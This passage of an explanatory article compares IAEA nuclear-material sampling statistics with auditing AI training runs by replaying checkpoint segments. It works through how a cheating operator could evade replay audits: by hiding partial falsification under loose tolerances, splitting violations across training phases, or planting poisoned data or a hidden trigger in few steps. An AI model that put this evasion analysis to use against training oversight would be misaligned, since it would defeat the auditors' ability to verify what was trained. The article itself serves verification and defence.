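When *D* = 1, the formula reduces to *n* = *N*(1 − β), and the chance of detection is the share of the run that the inspector replays. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its system for verifying other scientists' training runs. The inspector replays ten random segments. If an operator tampered with only one segment, perhaps to plant a hidden trigger, the inspector would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of catching it in the runs the paper tested.

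Computer security researchers use much the same calculation as the IAEA. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present AFTune, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the customer's data. The customer acts as the inspector, with the company as the operator. AFTune divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps, and recomputes a random selection of them in a protected part of a processor that the company cannot alter. In their example, the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10. They put the chance of detection at about 65%, and the exact hypergeometric calculation gives 65.3%.

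They also offer a shortcut, 1 − (1 − π)^*k*, where π is the share of blocks the customer checks and *k* is the number of bad blocks. This is the IAEA's formula rearranged, with π for *n*/*N* and *k* for *D*. It gives 63.4% in the example, slightly below the exact value, as expected from the derivation above.

Nguyen and colleagues use a different shortcut. If a share *s* of the segments is false, each draw hits an honest segment with probability at most 1 − *s*, so *n* draws all miss the false ones with probability at most (1 − *s*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of catching a run with 10% of its segments false, they need 29 replays, however long the run is. Both shortcuts overestimate the sample needed. The IAEA's formula is more accurate when the sample is larger than the number of falsified items, as it usually is in a plutonium store. For the 200 cans, the shortcut of Nguyen and colleagues would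 require 114 measurements instead of 88. Their shortcut is better when falsified items outnumber the sample, as in the AFTune example.

### Why shorter segments reduce the replayed share

When *D* is large, the IAEA's formula takes a simpler form. The term β^(1/*D*) equals *e* raised to the power −ln(1/β)/*D*, and for a large *D* this is close to 1 − ln(1/β)/*D*. Therefore

*n* ≈ (*N*/*D*) ln(1/β) ≈ (*Nx*/*M*) ln(1/β).

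Here *Nx* is the total content of the stratum. The sample size is the total content divided by the goal amount, times a factor that depends only on the acceptable risk: 2.3 for a detection probability of 90% and 3.0 for 95%. For a given total content, the sample size does not depend on the size of the individual items. The IAEA manual derives the same expression from game theory, where the diverter chooses the items that give the best chance of escape and the inspector chooses the samples that minimize this best chance.

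In the manual's uranium plant, item size has little effect on the number of measurements needed. One stratum has 12,000 items of 20 kg and another has 47,760 items of 5 kg, so their totals are nearly equal. The inspector needs 470 measurements in the first and 475 in the second, although the second has about four times as many items.

For a training audit, this is the most useful property of the method. If the number of replays stays about the same while each replay gets shorter, the total computing for the audit falls. Suppose the goal amount is 1% of a run's computing and the inspector wants a 90% chance of detection:

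| Segments in the run | Segments a cheat must falsify (*D*) | Replays | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 206 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 228 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | 0.23% |

A nuclear inspector, by contrast, has to take the cans as the operator packed them, and would gain nothing from smaller ones. If the operator repacked the 400 kg of plutonium into 2,000 cans of 0.2 kg, *D* would rise to 40 and the sample would rise from 88 to 112 cans. The inspector would measure under 6% of the plutonium instead of 44%, but the inspection would take longer because a small can takes about as much work to weigh and measure as a large one. Replay differs because the work depends mainly on the number of steps in the segment.

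But shorter segments mean more checkpoints to store, and training pauses while the system saves each one, as Shavit notes. At 2 terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints fill 20 petabytes and 100,000 fill 200. Going from 10,000 segments to 100,000 would save about 2% of the run's computing but require another 180 petabytes of storage. Many operators would probably prefer 10,000 segments.

Jin and colleagues measured this trade-off while fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model with 14 billion parameters. With blocks of four layers and 16 steps, their system slowed training by 11% and stored 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. With blocks of two layers and four steps, it slowed training by 28% and stored 304 gigabytes. The smaller blocks were an eighth of the size but took about a quarter as long to verify (30 seconds instead of 122), so some of the verification work did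 not shrink with the block. Hashing accounts for most of the slowdown. The system has to hash the intermediate results between layers at every step, and an auditor who replays the whole model would not need those hashes.

To reduce storage, Nguyen and colleagues have the operator commit to the checkpoints of one epoch (a full pass through the training data) at a time, keep those that the inspector draws and delete the others. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but the operator learns part of the sample before the run ends. Large language models are trained on most of their data only once or a few times, so auditing them would need intervals much shorter than an epoch.

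The time needed to load checkpoints also limits how short segments can usefully be. Over the connection in the earlier example, loading 2-terabyte checkpoints for 228 replays takes more than four days, whether a segment contains 1,000 steps or ten. Once replaying a segment takes less time than loading its checkpoint, using shorter segments saves the inspector very little time.

### When a cheat falsifies less than a whole segment

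The falling shares in the table depend on *D* growing tenfold whenever segments become ten times shorter. This happens if an operator cheats by falsifying whole segments, for example by skipping part of the training and inventing the record for it. Jin and colleagues calculate that a customer who checks 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of catching a company that skipped a quarter of the steps, and a 99% chance if it skipped half.

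Tampering with the weights at a single step is harder to detect. Suppose the company alters a fifth of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model and the customer checks 30% of the blocks. If each block covers four layers, the company needs to tamper with only two blocks, and the chance of detection is 51%. If each block covers two layers, the company must tamper with four blocks, and the chance rises to 76%. Dividing the training run into more steps would not help, because all the tampering falls within one step.

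In the extreme case, all the forbidden data fits into one step, and *D* stays at 1 however short the segments are. Fine-tuning often uses small batches, which limit how much forbidden data one step can hold. Jin and colleagues consider an attack that needed 1,401 poisoned training examples. In their setup, these fill at least 22 blocks of four steps each, so a customer who checks 10% of the blocks where training data enters the model has a 90% chance of catching the attack.

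A cheat can instead falsify a little of many segments. The inspector is then more likely to draw a falsified segment but less likely to recognise it. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one forged segment passed because 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and the tolerance was loose. An operator diverting spent fuel has the same choice. Krieger and colleagues calculate that the operator can collect 8 kg of plutonium by emptying 4 assemblies or by removing one of the 96 fuel pins from each of 384 assemblies. An inspector who relied on the fuel's glow would detect the 4 empty assemblies but would pass all 384 that were missing one pin.

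## Sample size when the inspector measures how much is missing

An operator who wants 8 kg of plutonium from the store of 200 cans can take 40 grams, or 2%, from each one. Every can is then short, but each still holds 1.96 kg and will pass a test that only shows whether it is roughly full. To find this kind of loss, the inspector has to measure each sampled can's content and judge whether the gap between the measured and declared values is larger than measurement error can explain. The IAEA calls this a variables test.

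### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA divides defects into three sizes. A gross defect is an item missing all or most of its declared material. A partial defect still contains some fraction of the material, and a bias defect is missing only a small fraction. The definitions contain no percentages, and in practice the boundaries depend on what the available instruments can detect.

Crude tests are enough to find gross defects. The IAEA's statistics manual (1982) gives the example of tipping a container to feel whether it is about as heavy as the records say, which should expose any container with less than half its declared content. To find partial defects, inspectors can weigh items and measure the radiation they give off. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the relative uncertainty of these non-destructive measurements at 1–10%. To find bias defects, inspectors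 need laboratory analysis of a sample from the item, which typically has an uncertainty of 0.1–1%.

### When a low reading counts as a defect

Even when nothing is missing from a can, its reading rarely matches the declared value exactly, so the inspector needs a rule for how low is too low. Under the IAEA procedure that Bevill and colleagues describe, an item counts as defective if its reading is more than three standard deviations below the declared value. The relative standard deviation, δ, is the typical size of the measurement error as a share of the content. The IAEA estimates it from the differences between operators' and inspectors' values over many past inspections.

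Suppose an item should contain *x* and the operator has removed a share *q* of it. The readings scatter around the true content, (1 − *q*)*x*, with a standard deviation of δ(1 − *q*)*x*. The alarm limit is (1 − 3δ)*x*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the identification probability is

*P* = 1 − Φ((3δ − *q*) / ((1 − *q*)δ)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. An operator who takes the goal amount *M* in equal parts from *r* items removes a share *q* = *M*/(*rx*) from each. (Operators can also understate what they receive and remove the surplus later. The inspector then looks for readings that are too high, and 1 − *q* in the formula becomes 1 + *q*.)

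With 2% missing from a can, an inspector whose instrument has a 10% error recognises the defect with probability 0.002. At a 1% error the probability is 0.15, and at 0.2% it is nearly 1. Measuring several cans improves the odds. If the inspector measures ten of the short cans at 1% and the errors are independent, the chance of recognising at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.154)¹⁰ ≈ 81%.

An alarm limit of two standard deviations would raise this to 99.9%. But if inspectors measured ten cans with nothing missing, it would also raise the chance of a false alarm from 1.3% to 21%, and they have to follow up every alarm.

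The 81% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. Some errors are systematic, meaning they stay the same over a series of measurements. A badly calibrated scale, for example, might read 1% too high all day. If the whole error is shared, all ten readings are wrong by the same amount, and ten cans give the inspector no better chance than one, about 15%. If half of the error's variance is shared and half is independent, the chance is about 53%. Inspectors can estimate a systematic error by measuring reference standards and correct for it, but some unknown part always remains.

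So far the inspector has used each measured value only to pass or fail a can, which the IAEA calls a variables test in attribute mode. An inspector can instead use the values to estimate how much is missing from the whole stratum, as the IAEA does with the D statistic and other totals covered in a later section. Averaging ten independent readings with a 1% error reduces the error to about 0.3%, so a 2% shortfall stands out. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the readings share. If only a few cans have larger defects, a sample just large enough to estimate the total may also include none of them. Inspectors following the manual therefore calculate a sample size for each use and take the larger one.

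### How the operator spreads the loss

An operator can take 8 kg from the store by emptying four cans, taking a little from all 200, or doing something in between. The table shows how likely an inspector is to recognise a tampered can once it is sampled in each case, and the chance of detection if the inspector measures 88 cans with the 10% instrument.

| Cans falsified | Missing from each | Recognised at 10% error | At 1% | At 0.2% | Detection with 88 cans at 10% |
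|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | over 99% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| 40 | 10% | 0.013 | 1 | 1 | 21% |
| 100 | 4% | 0.003 | 0.85 | 1 | 14% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.15 | 1 | 17% |

The last column combines selection and identification. A sample of *n* items from *N* may include none of the *r* defective ones, or one, or several, and the inspector fails only by missing every defect in the sample. The detection probability is therefore

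*DP*(*r*) = 1 − Σ *S*(*i*) (1 − *P*)ⁱ,

where *S*(*i*) = C(*r*, *i*) C(*N* − *r*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*) is the chance that the sample contains exactly *i* defective items. As *r* grows, the inspector draws more defective cans but recognises each one less often, so the detection probability can rise and fall several times. This is why the IAEA calculates *DP*(*r*) for many values of *r* and reports the lowest.

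For the 88 crude measurements, that probability is about 14%. Even this overstates how well the test detects missing material, because 88 cans with nothing missing would set off at least one false alarm about 11% of the time. An inspector who planned only for empty cans would have thought the detection probability was 90%. The IAEA's glossary warns that the detection probability achieved can be lower than the one used to choose the sample size, because it also depends on how well the instruments identify defects.

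### Many crude measurements and a few precise ones

Sending all 88 cans to a laboratory would solve the problem but would be very expensive. An operator who takes only a little from each can has to take from many cans, so a small sample will probably include one of them. The inspector therefore needs to measure only a few cans precisely. A nested plan divides the total sample among two or three measurement methods and assigns the fewest items to the most precise one.

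To find the sizes, the manual asks how large a share γ of an item the operator could remove without the crude test revealing it. For a test like tipping a container, γ might be 0.5. For an instrument with error δ, the manual suggests γ = 4δ. An operator who stays below this limit must falsify at least *M*/(γ*x*) items, so the sample for the better instrument is

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(γ*x*/*M*)), rounded up.

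This is the pass-or-fail formula with γ*x* in place of *x*. In the manual's uranium plant, the 470 tests calculated earlier for the 20 kg containers protect only against empty ones. If the crude instrument has an error of 5%, γ is 0.2. The operator must then take material from at least 375 containers, and 96 precise measurements are enough. When the formula gives only one or two measurements, the manual recommends at least three, because inspectors also need the values for other calculations.

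In the plutonium store, γ is 0.4 for the 10% instrument, so an operator who wants to avoid detection by it must take from at least 10 cans, and the inspector has to measure 42 cans at 1% or better. For the 1% instrument, γ is 0.04 and the operator must take from at least 100 cans, so 5 measurements at 0.2% are enough. The full plan is to measure 46 cans at 10%, 37 at 1% and 5 at 0.2%, and only the last 5 require a laboratory. If the formula for identification probability holds, this plan gives at least a 90% chance of detection however many cans the operator takes from.

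The plan is more cautious than it needs to be because it treats the crude instrument as useless for losses below 40%, although the instrument would reveal a 30% loss about half the time. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, showed that better approximations allow smaller samples that are still conservative. Franklin (1988), in *A Comparison of Some Algorithms for Sample Size Determination in Inventory Verification*, gave a method that counts what the less precise measurements contribute and can handle any pattern of shared errors.

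In the plutonium store, counting the crude instrument's contribution would reduce the number of better measurements the inspector needs from 42 to 14 if all errors are independent. If the crude instrument's error is entirely shared, the inspector needs 24, because when the instrument reads too high on one can, it reads too high on all of them. Lu and colleagues assume entirely shared error in their main method and treat independent errors as the less conservative case. An inspector who does not know how much of the error is shared has good reason to assume that all of it is.

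### The worst case in a spent fuel pond

Spent fuel is a useful test of these plans because an operator can only divert whole fuel pins. In *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling*, Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021) used the same pond of 2,500 assemblies as Krieger and colleagues. They assumed three instruments with sharp detection limits. With a simple viewer for the ultraviolet glow, an inspector recognises only assemblies that have lost every pin. With a digital version of the viewer, the inspector can detect the loss of about 30% of the pins. With a tomograph, which builds up a cross-section of the assembly from its gamma rays, the inspector can detect the loss of a single pin.

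In their example, the inspector checks 10 assemblies with the simple viewer, 65 with the digital one and 25 with the tomograph. The chance of detection then depends on how the operator collects the 384 pins that contain 8 kg:

| Pins from each assembly | Assemblies falsified | Measurements that could reveal it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
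| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 1 | 384 | 25 | over 98% |

The operator's best plan is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just below the digital viewer's limit. Taking one more pin from each would triple the risk of detection, and taking a single pin from each of 384 assemblies would make detection almost certain. An inspector who considered only the two extremes would miss this worst case.

Joyce and colleagues also tested the usual assumption that the operator takes the same amount from every falsified item. For a second pond, with 2,000 assemblies, they used a plan designed to give a 50% chance of detection if the operator took equal amounts. They then had the operator take 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10. This raised the chance of detection to about 91%, so this uneven mixture was worse for the operator. Other uneven mixtures might not be, and Joyce and colleagues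 call for a systematic search for ones that expose weaknesses in inspection plans.

They simulated the inspection thousands of times and counted how often it succeeded. The simulations exposed an error in an earlier formula by Krieger and colleagues, which implied that using the less precise instruments first would lower the chance of detection. The order makes no difference, as Joyce and colleagues later proved.

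### Splitting the loss among several strata

An operator can also divide the goal amount between strata. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching what is missing from one stratum and a 60% chance in another, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%. *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model For Safeguards* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to test its software. It is hard to find the division that minimizes this combined probability.

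Bevill and colleagues worked through an example of a uranium enrichment plant, using invented but realistic figures. The plant's cylinders of depleted, enriched and natural uranium form three strata, with three measuring instruments for each. The table shows the division with the lowest chance of detection.

| Stratum | Cylinders | Content of each | One significant quantity | Cylinders measured | Operator takes | Chance of detection |
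|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | 700 | 5,333 kg uranium | 20,000 kg uranium | 29 | 4,040 kg (0.202 of the goal) | 2.6% |
| Enriched | 500 | 60 kg uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 44 | 59.8 kg (0.798 of the goal) | 8.8% |
| Natural | 600 | 8,000 kg uranium | 10,000 kg uranium | 64 | nothing | 0% |

The combined chance of detection is 11.2%. If the operator had to take the whole amount from one stratum, natural uranium would be the best choice, with a 13.2% chance of detection. But the combination that is worst for the inspector contains no natural uranium, so an inspector could not have found it by looking for the weakest stratum.

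The enriched share is just small enough to come from one cylinder, and the inspector measures only 44 of the 500 (8.8%). For the rest, under the identification formula, the operator does best to skim about 0.3% from each of roughly 250 depleted cylinders. The best instrument for that stratum has an error of 0.5%, so the inspector would seldom notice the loss. The operator therefore combines a gross defect in the enriched stratum with bias defects in the depleted one.

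Bevill and colleagues found a larger effect in an example with four plutonium strata. The inspector had at least a 90.8% chance of detecting the loss when the operator took the whole goal amount from a single stratum. That chance fell to 84.6% when the operator divided the amount among strata in the most favorable way the study found.

The 1982 manual's rule is that dividing the goal amount gives the operator no advantage. This holds for the manual's simplified model, where each extra kilogram taken reduces the chance of escaping detection by the same factor. These results differ because the first 60 kg of uranium-235 in the enrichment plant can come from a single cylinder, but taking a few more kilograms requires a second, so the risk of detection jumps. Imperfect instruments also make the risk uneven in other ways.

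This unevenness also means that a program that starts from one division and makes small improvements can get stuck at a division that is better than similar ones but may not be the best. Bevill and colleagues calculated the lowest detection probability in each stratum for 100 amounts of material. They combined the strata two at a time, keeping only the combinations that gave the operator more material or less risk than the alternatives. After the initial calculations, this took less than 0.3 seconds for the uranium plant, compared with 15 seconds for trying every combination. Because they considered only a limited set of amounts, the true worst case may be slightly worse than the one they found. They suggest that inspectors could use the method to move measurements between strata until the worst case is as good as the budget allows.

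### Testing the assumptions about instruments

All these figures model instrument behaviour with the normal distribution, which is convenient. But the people who read an instrument may use their own judgement, so the actual chance of noticing a defect may differ from the one the formula gives.

Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation*, tested this with typical IAEA inspection data. Their simulation estimated an inspection's detection probability for losses from zero to two significant quantities. After confirming that it agreed with the IAEA's models, they changed the assumptions one at a time. When operators could take unequal amounts, the results suggested "significant complexity in the effectiveness of partial defect measurements". They also varied the error assigned to crude tests and replaced the normal distribution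 with other distributions.

For one comparison, they measured fuel elements from research reactors with the HM-5, a hand-held radiation detector, while removing fuel plates, and recorded how the detector's performance changed. They fitted a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and used it in the simulation. Joyce and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, consider the logistic curve the most realistic option because instruments' performance followed it in such experiments.

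The choice of curve matters most near an instrument's limit, because a well-informed operator would remove an amount close to that limit. In the pond, a sharp limit at 30% means that the digital viewer never detects the removal of 28 pins. If inspectors with the real device noticed even a quarter of such cases, the chance of detecting the operator's best plan in the table would rise from 13% to about 21%, and the operator would do better to empty four assemblies.

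### Planning replays against the cheat's best strategy

Replay is also a variables test in attribute mode. Its tolerance, which the next section examines, serves as the alarm limit. An auditor who assumes that every falsified segment will fail replay makes the same mistake as an inspector who plans only for empty cans and overlooks partly emptied ones.

In the earlier run of 10,000 segments, replaying 228 gave a 90% chance of catching an operator who falsified 100 whole segments. But the forged segment that passed in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues was 30% false. If an operator can reliably hide falsifying 30% of a segment, it can spread the same violation over 334 segments, and all 228 replays may pass.

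A nested plan would help here too. The auditor could replay 159 segments with the loose tolerance and 69 under stricter conditions that allow a much tighter tolerance, such as the same type of chip and the same software. If the loose tolerance hid only 3% of a segment, 7 strict replays would be enough. The 69 strict replays help only if the auditor can recognise a segment that is 30% false. If most of them share an unnoticed software fault, they give little more protection than a single replay.

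Auditors could measure how good their test is by copying the fuel-plate experiment. They would falsify a known share of a segment, replay it, and repeat this for different shares, models and kinds of falsification. This would show how the probability of identification varies with the share falsified, so auditors wouldn't have to guess it. Making false training segments is cheaper and safer than taking fuel elements apart, so auditors could run far more trials than nuclear inspectors can. However, the trials would cover only the kinds of falsification that auditors think of. This is a bigger limitation for training runs than for nuclear fuel, because a fuel pin is either there or not, while a cheat may find an untested way to produce false weights.

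### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as strata

The phases of training differ in content and in how an inspector can check them. Pretraining has many similar steps on a fixed set of text, while fine-tuning may have only a few steps. In reinforcement learning, the model usually generates its own practice answers, so the inspector has to check both how the operator produced these answers and how training on them changed the weights. Each phase is therefore a separate stratum that needs its own sample, tests and estimate of how often those tests miss a defect.

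Sampling each phase separately is not enough if the operator can split one violation across phases. Suppose the rule limits total computing, and the goal amount equals 10 pretraining segments. The run has 10,000 pretraining segments and 300 reinforcement learning segments that each use as much computing as 8 pretraining segments. Assume that every replay of a false segment exposes it. To reach the goal amount within one phase, the operator must falsify 10 pretraining segments or 2 reinforcement learning segments. An auditor who plans for each phase separately needs 2,057 replays in pretraining and 206 in reinforcement learning to have at least a 90% chance of catching a violation that falls entirely within one phase.

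But the operator can falsify one reinforcement learning segment and two pretraining segments, which also add up to 10. The reinforcement learning segment escapes detection with probability 0.31, and both pretraining segments escape with probability 0.63, so the combined chance of escape is about 20%, twice what the auditor planned for. As with the enriched uranium cylinder, one large item supplies most of the goal amount at a modest risk.

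The auditor could correct this by calculating the reinforcement learning sample from the exact ratio 10/8 instead of rounding it up to 2. Rounding up is safe for a single stratum but not when the operator can make up the difference elsewhere. This correction raises the sample from 206 to 253 of the 300 segments and brings the chance of escape back below 10%. The auditor could use much less computing by requiring more frequent checkpoints, so that each long segment becomes eight short ones. The auditor would then need 494 short replays, which use as much computing as 62 long ones.

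This works because an operation in pretraining counts the same as one in reinforcement learning. But the IAEA has to convert between nuclear materials, and it uses its significant quantities as the conversion rates. Bevill and colleagues call their own use of these rates a drastic simplification, since a state would have to process each material differently before combining the materials.

For rules about dangerous content or capabilities, auditors do not have even a rough rate of this kind. An operator might teach a model some forbidden biology in pretraining and then use a little reinforcement learning to make it apply that knowledge. Each part might stay below the limit for its own phase, and their joint effect could be larger than the sum of their separate effects. To find the worst split, the auditor would need to know how much of one kind of training can replace a given amount of the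 other. Until researchers can measure that, the cautious choice is to set a low goal amount for every phase and to replay in full any phase short enough to allow it.

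## Honest differences between a training run and its replay

Replay has measurement error, as a scale does. An inspector who replays an honestly reported segment usually gets model weights that differ slightly from the declared ones, unless both sides have taken special care to prevent this. The tolerance has to allow for these differences.

### Why the same steps give different weights

Computers store most of the values used in training with a fixed number of significant digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

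Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split each long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that different GPU models split the work differently because their computing units and memory differ. They trained the same small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on each type gave the same results, but the weights differed between types.

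*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some hardware calculates *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and some with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different platforms also draw different random numbers from the same seed, which makes two runs diverge completely. An incomplete checkpoint can also make a replay differ. According to *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the inspector needs the weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generator, and the positions in the data and the learning-rate schedule. Inspectors can demand fuller records to supply missing information, but these don't remove rounding differences.

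### How the gap grows

A rounding difference in one step changes the weights from which the next step starts. Srivastava and colleagues found that the distance between models on different GPUs kept increasing over the course of training. A simple model shows how segment length matters. Let each step add a fresh difference of size *u* and enlarge the existing gap by a share λ. After *k* steps the gap is

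*u*((1 + λ)^*k* − 1)/λ.

With λ = 0.01, the gap is 64*u* after 50 steps and about 2 million *u* after 1,000. The real growth rate depends on the model and the stage of training, but a tolerance that suits 50-step segments may be useless for 1,000-step ones. Short segments keep honest drift small and also reduce the computation an audit needs.

The distance in Shavit's test has another weakness, which is that weights move much less per step late in a run, when developers have lowered the learning rate. A fixed tolerance then allows a larger share of a segment's movement to be false. Nguyen and colleagues instead divide the gap by the distance that the weights travelled in the replay:

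*e* = ‖*W*′ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*ᵢ₊ₖ‖ / ‖*W*′ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*ᵢ‖.

A perfect match gives *e* = 0. If the declared end checkpoint is just a copy of the starting one, *e* = 1.

### Where the tolerance comes from

The IAEA can base its alarm limits on more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements, each paired with the value the operator declared. Analysts use the pairs to estimate random and systematic errors, and experts from laboratories, facilities and national authorities then agree on figures for each method and type of material. *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the current figures. They describe what a typical laboratory or inspector should achieve under normal conditions, so they include sources of error that nobody has identified.

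Small data sets give poor estimates of how many items to measure. Burr et al. (2016) simulated inspectors who calculated this number from earlier paired measurements, in a case where the right answer was 22. The typical error was about 13 items with only four earlier pairs, and six to eight with larger sets.

Nothing comparable to the IAEA's database seems to exist for training segments. The closest equivalent covers inference (running a finished model). Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, ran 50 inputs through each of several models on four types of GPU and recorded how much the results of each operation differed. They set tolerances at three times the largest differences. These tolerances raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, and none of the simulated attackers changed a model's output while staying within them.

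Yao and colleagues also tried tolerances derived from the theory of rounding, which need no calibration data. For language models, these were 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured tolerances. Even with a less cautious version of the theory, attackers succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Measured tolerances are much better, but they require calibration data. The differences in this study were tiny and did not build up from the first operation to the last, but training feeds the results of each step into the next thousands of times, so differences could build up.

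Auditors could build a database of honest differences for training runs faster than the IAEA built its own for nuclear material. A laboratory can train a model itself, so it knows the record is honest, and then replay segments of the run on every common type of chip. The IAEA can rarely be that certain about what is in an operator's drums. But the training data­base would go out of date sooner, because developers keep changing their chips, software and training methods, while plutonium stays the same.

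### What SciCheck measured

In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues tested replay on three kinds of small neural network. A multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) sorted particle-physics events, a convolutional network (a design for images) told cats from dogs, and an autoencoder learned to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. Each had about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The main experiment consisted of 1,620 honest and dishonest runs.

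For each set of runs, the inspector first trained a reference model and replayed segments of that run. The inspector set the tolerance at ten times the largest relative error in those replays, with a minimum of 0.0001, then audited the operator's run by replaying ten random segments of 50 steps each.

The inspector also compared statistics of the operator's gradients, the adjustments that each step calculates for the weights, with those of the reference run. This comparison exposed operators who reversed the sign of many gradient entries. If an operator reverses a share *s* of the entries, one measure of how consistent the gradients' direction is falls to (1 − 2*s*)² of its value in an honest run, or 16% at *s* = 0.3. But the comparison could not expose an operator who skipped training and submitted copied statistics with a little noise added. Replay alone did as well as replay and the comparison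 together on two of the networks, and slightly better on the convolutional one.

The operator who skipped training stopped partway through the run and declared the last genuine checkpoint again for every remaining step. Any segment made up entirely of these steps has a relative error of 1, which was above every tolerance in the study. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, the chance that ten draws miss them all is at most (1 − *s*)¹⁰.

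| Share fabricated | Upper limit on the pass rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Replay also caught every run in which the operator had reversed gradients or corrupted training labels, since this kind of tampering affects all segments.

The 49% comes from the convolutional network, where 22 of 45 runs with 10% fabrication passed. In 21 of them the inspector drew no fabricated segment. Each run had 83 segments, so the exact chance of drawing no fabricated segment was 30%, which predicts about 14 such runs. If the draws were independent, 21 or more would occur only about 1% of the time. However, the experiment had nine combinations of network and severity, so one odd result is weak evidence against the formula.

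The inspectors wrongly rejected none of the honest perceptrons and autoencoders, but 4.4% of the honest convolutional networks. Replay rejected 3%, and the gradient statistics rejected the rest. GPUs did not reproduce the convolutions exactly, and the resulting tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the reference run. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the medium-sized experiments twice with new reference runs, the false rejections by replay disappeared. As in the simulations by Burr et al., too little calibration data made the alarm limit unreliable.

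### The segment that passed with 15 steps missing

In the 22nd run, the inspector did draw a falsified segment. The operator had stopped training after 35 of the segment's 50 steps, but its relative error was 0.58, within the tolerance of 0.65. In safeguards terms, this was a partial defect, with 30% of the content missing, and the measurement was too crude to detect it.

When a segment is missing 15 of its 50 steps, the measured error is close to √(15/50) ≈ 0.55. This is the error we would expect if each step went in a random direction, because distance would then grow with the square root of the number of steps. If the weights moved in a straight line, the error would be 0.30. Under the square-root rule, an operator could omit 21 of 50 steps with a tolerance of 0.65 and 35 with a tolerance of 0.84, but none with a tolerance of 0.05.

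If the result from one forged segment generalizes, an operator facing a tolerance of 0.65 could compute only 29 of every 50 declared steps and use the other 42% of its chip time for something undeclared. Checking more segments would not help, because every segment would pass.

A tighter tolerance would easily have caught the forged segment. A tolerance of 0.65 means that the largest error in the reference run was 0.065. Setting the tolerance at three times that error, as Yao and colleagues did, would have lowered it to about 0.2. It would also have caused more false alarms in a system that already had some.

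It is hard to say how much of this applies to large models. The biggest network in SciCheck had about 500,000 parameters, while even a small language model has a billion or more. SciCheck used only one dataset for each type of network, and the forgers did not adapt their methods to the test. The audit also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. For a large model, an inspector would have to calibrate the tolerance on selected segments instead of a whole run.

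### False alarms over a whole audit

Each extra replay is another chance to accuse an honest operator. Assume that replay errors are normal and independent, and that the alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average honest error. An honest segment then fails with probability 0.00135. For the 228 replays in the earlier run of 10,000 segments, the chance of at least one false alarm is

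1 − (1 − 0.00135)²²⁸ ≈ 27%.

To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1%, the inspector has to hold the chance per replay to about 0.00004 by setting the alarm limit at about 3.9 standard deviations. An operator can then hide roughly 30% more in each segment.

A failed audit is much stronger evidence of cheating under the stricter limit. If one operator in 100 cheats and the audit catches 90% of cheats, only about 3% of failed audits involve a cheat under the three-standard-deviation rule. With a total false alarm probability of 1% and the same detection probability, almost half of failed audits do.

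The IAEA has traditionally accepted only samples with no defects, as Burr et al. note, and the arithmetic supports this practice. If an inspector forgives one failed replay, the false alarm probability falls from 27% to 4%, but the probability of catching 100 wholly false segments also falls, from 90% to 67%. Restoring the detection probability to 90% takes about 380 replays, and an honest operator would then fail about 10% of the time.

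Existing tests are too small to show that real false alarm rates are low enough. In SciCheck, replay rejected 3% of honest convolutional networks after ten segments each, a false alarm rate of about 0.3% per segment. At that rate, an audit with 228 replays would raise a false alarm about half the time. Yao and colleagues found no false alarms on 1,000 inputs, but that result does not rule out a rate of 0.3%.

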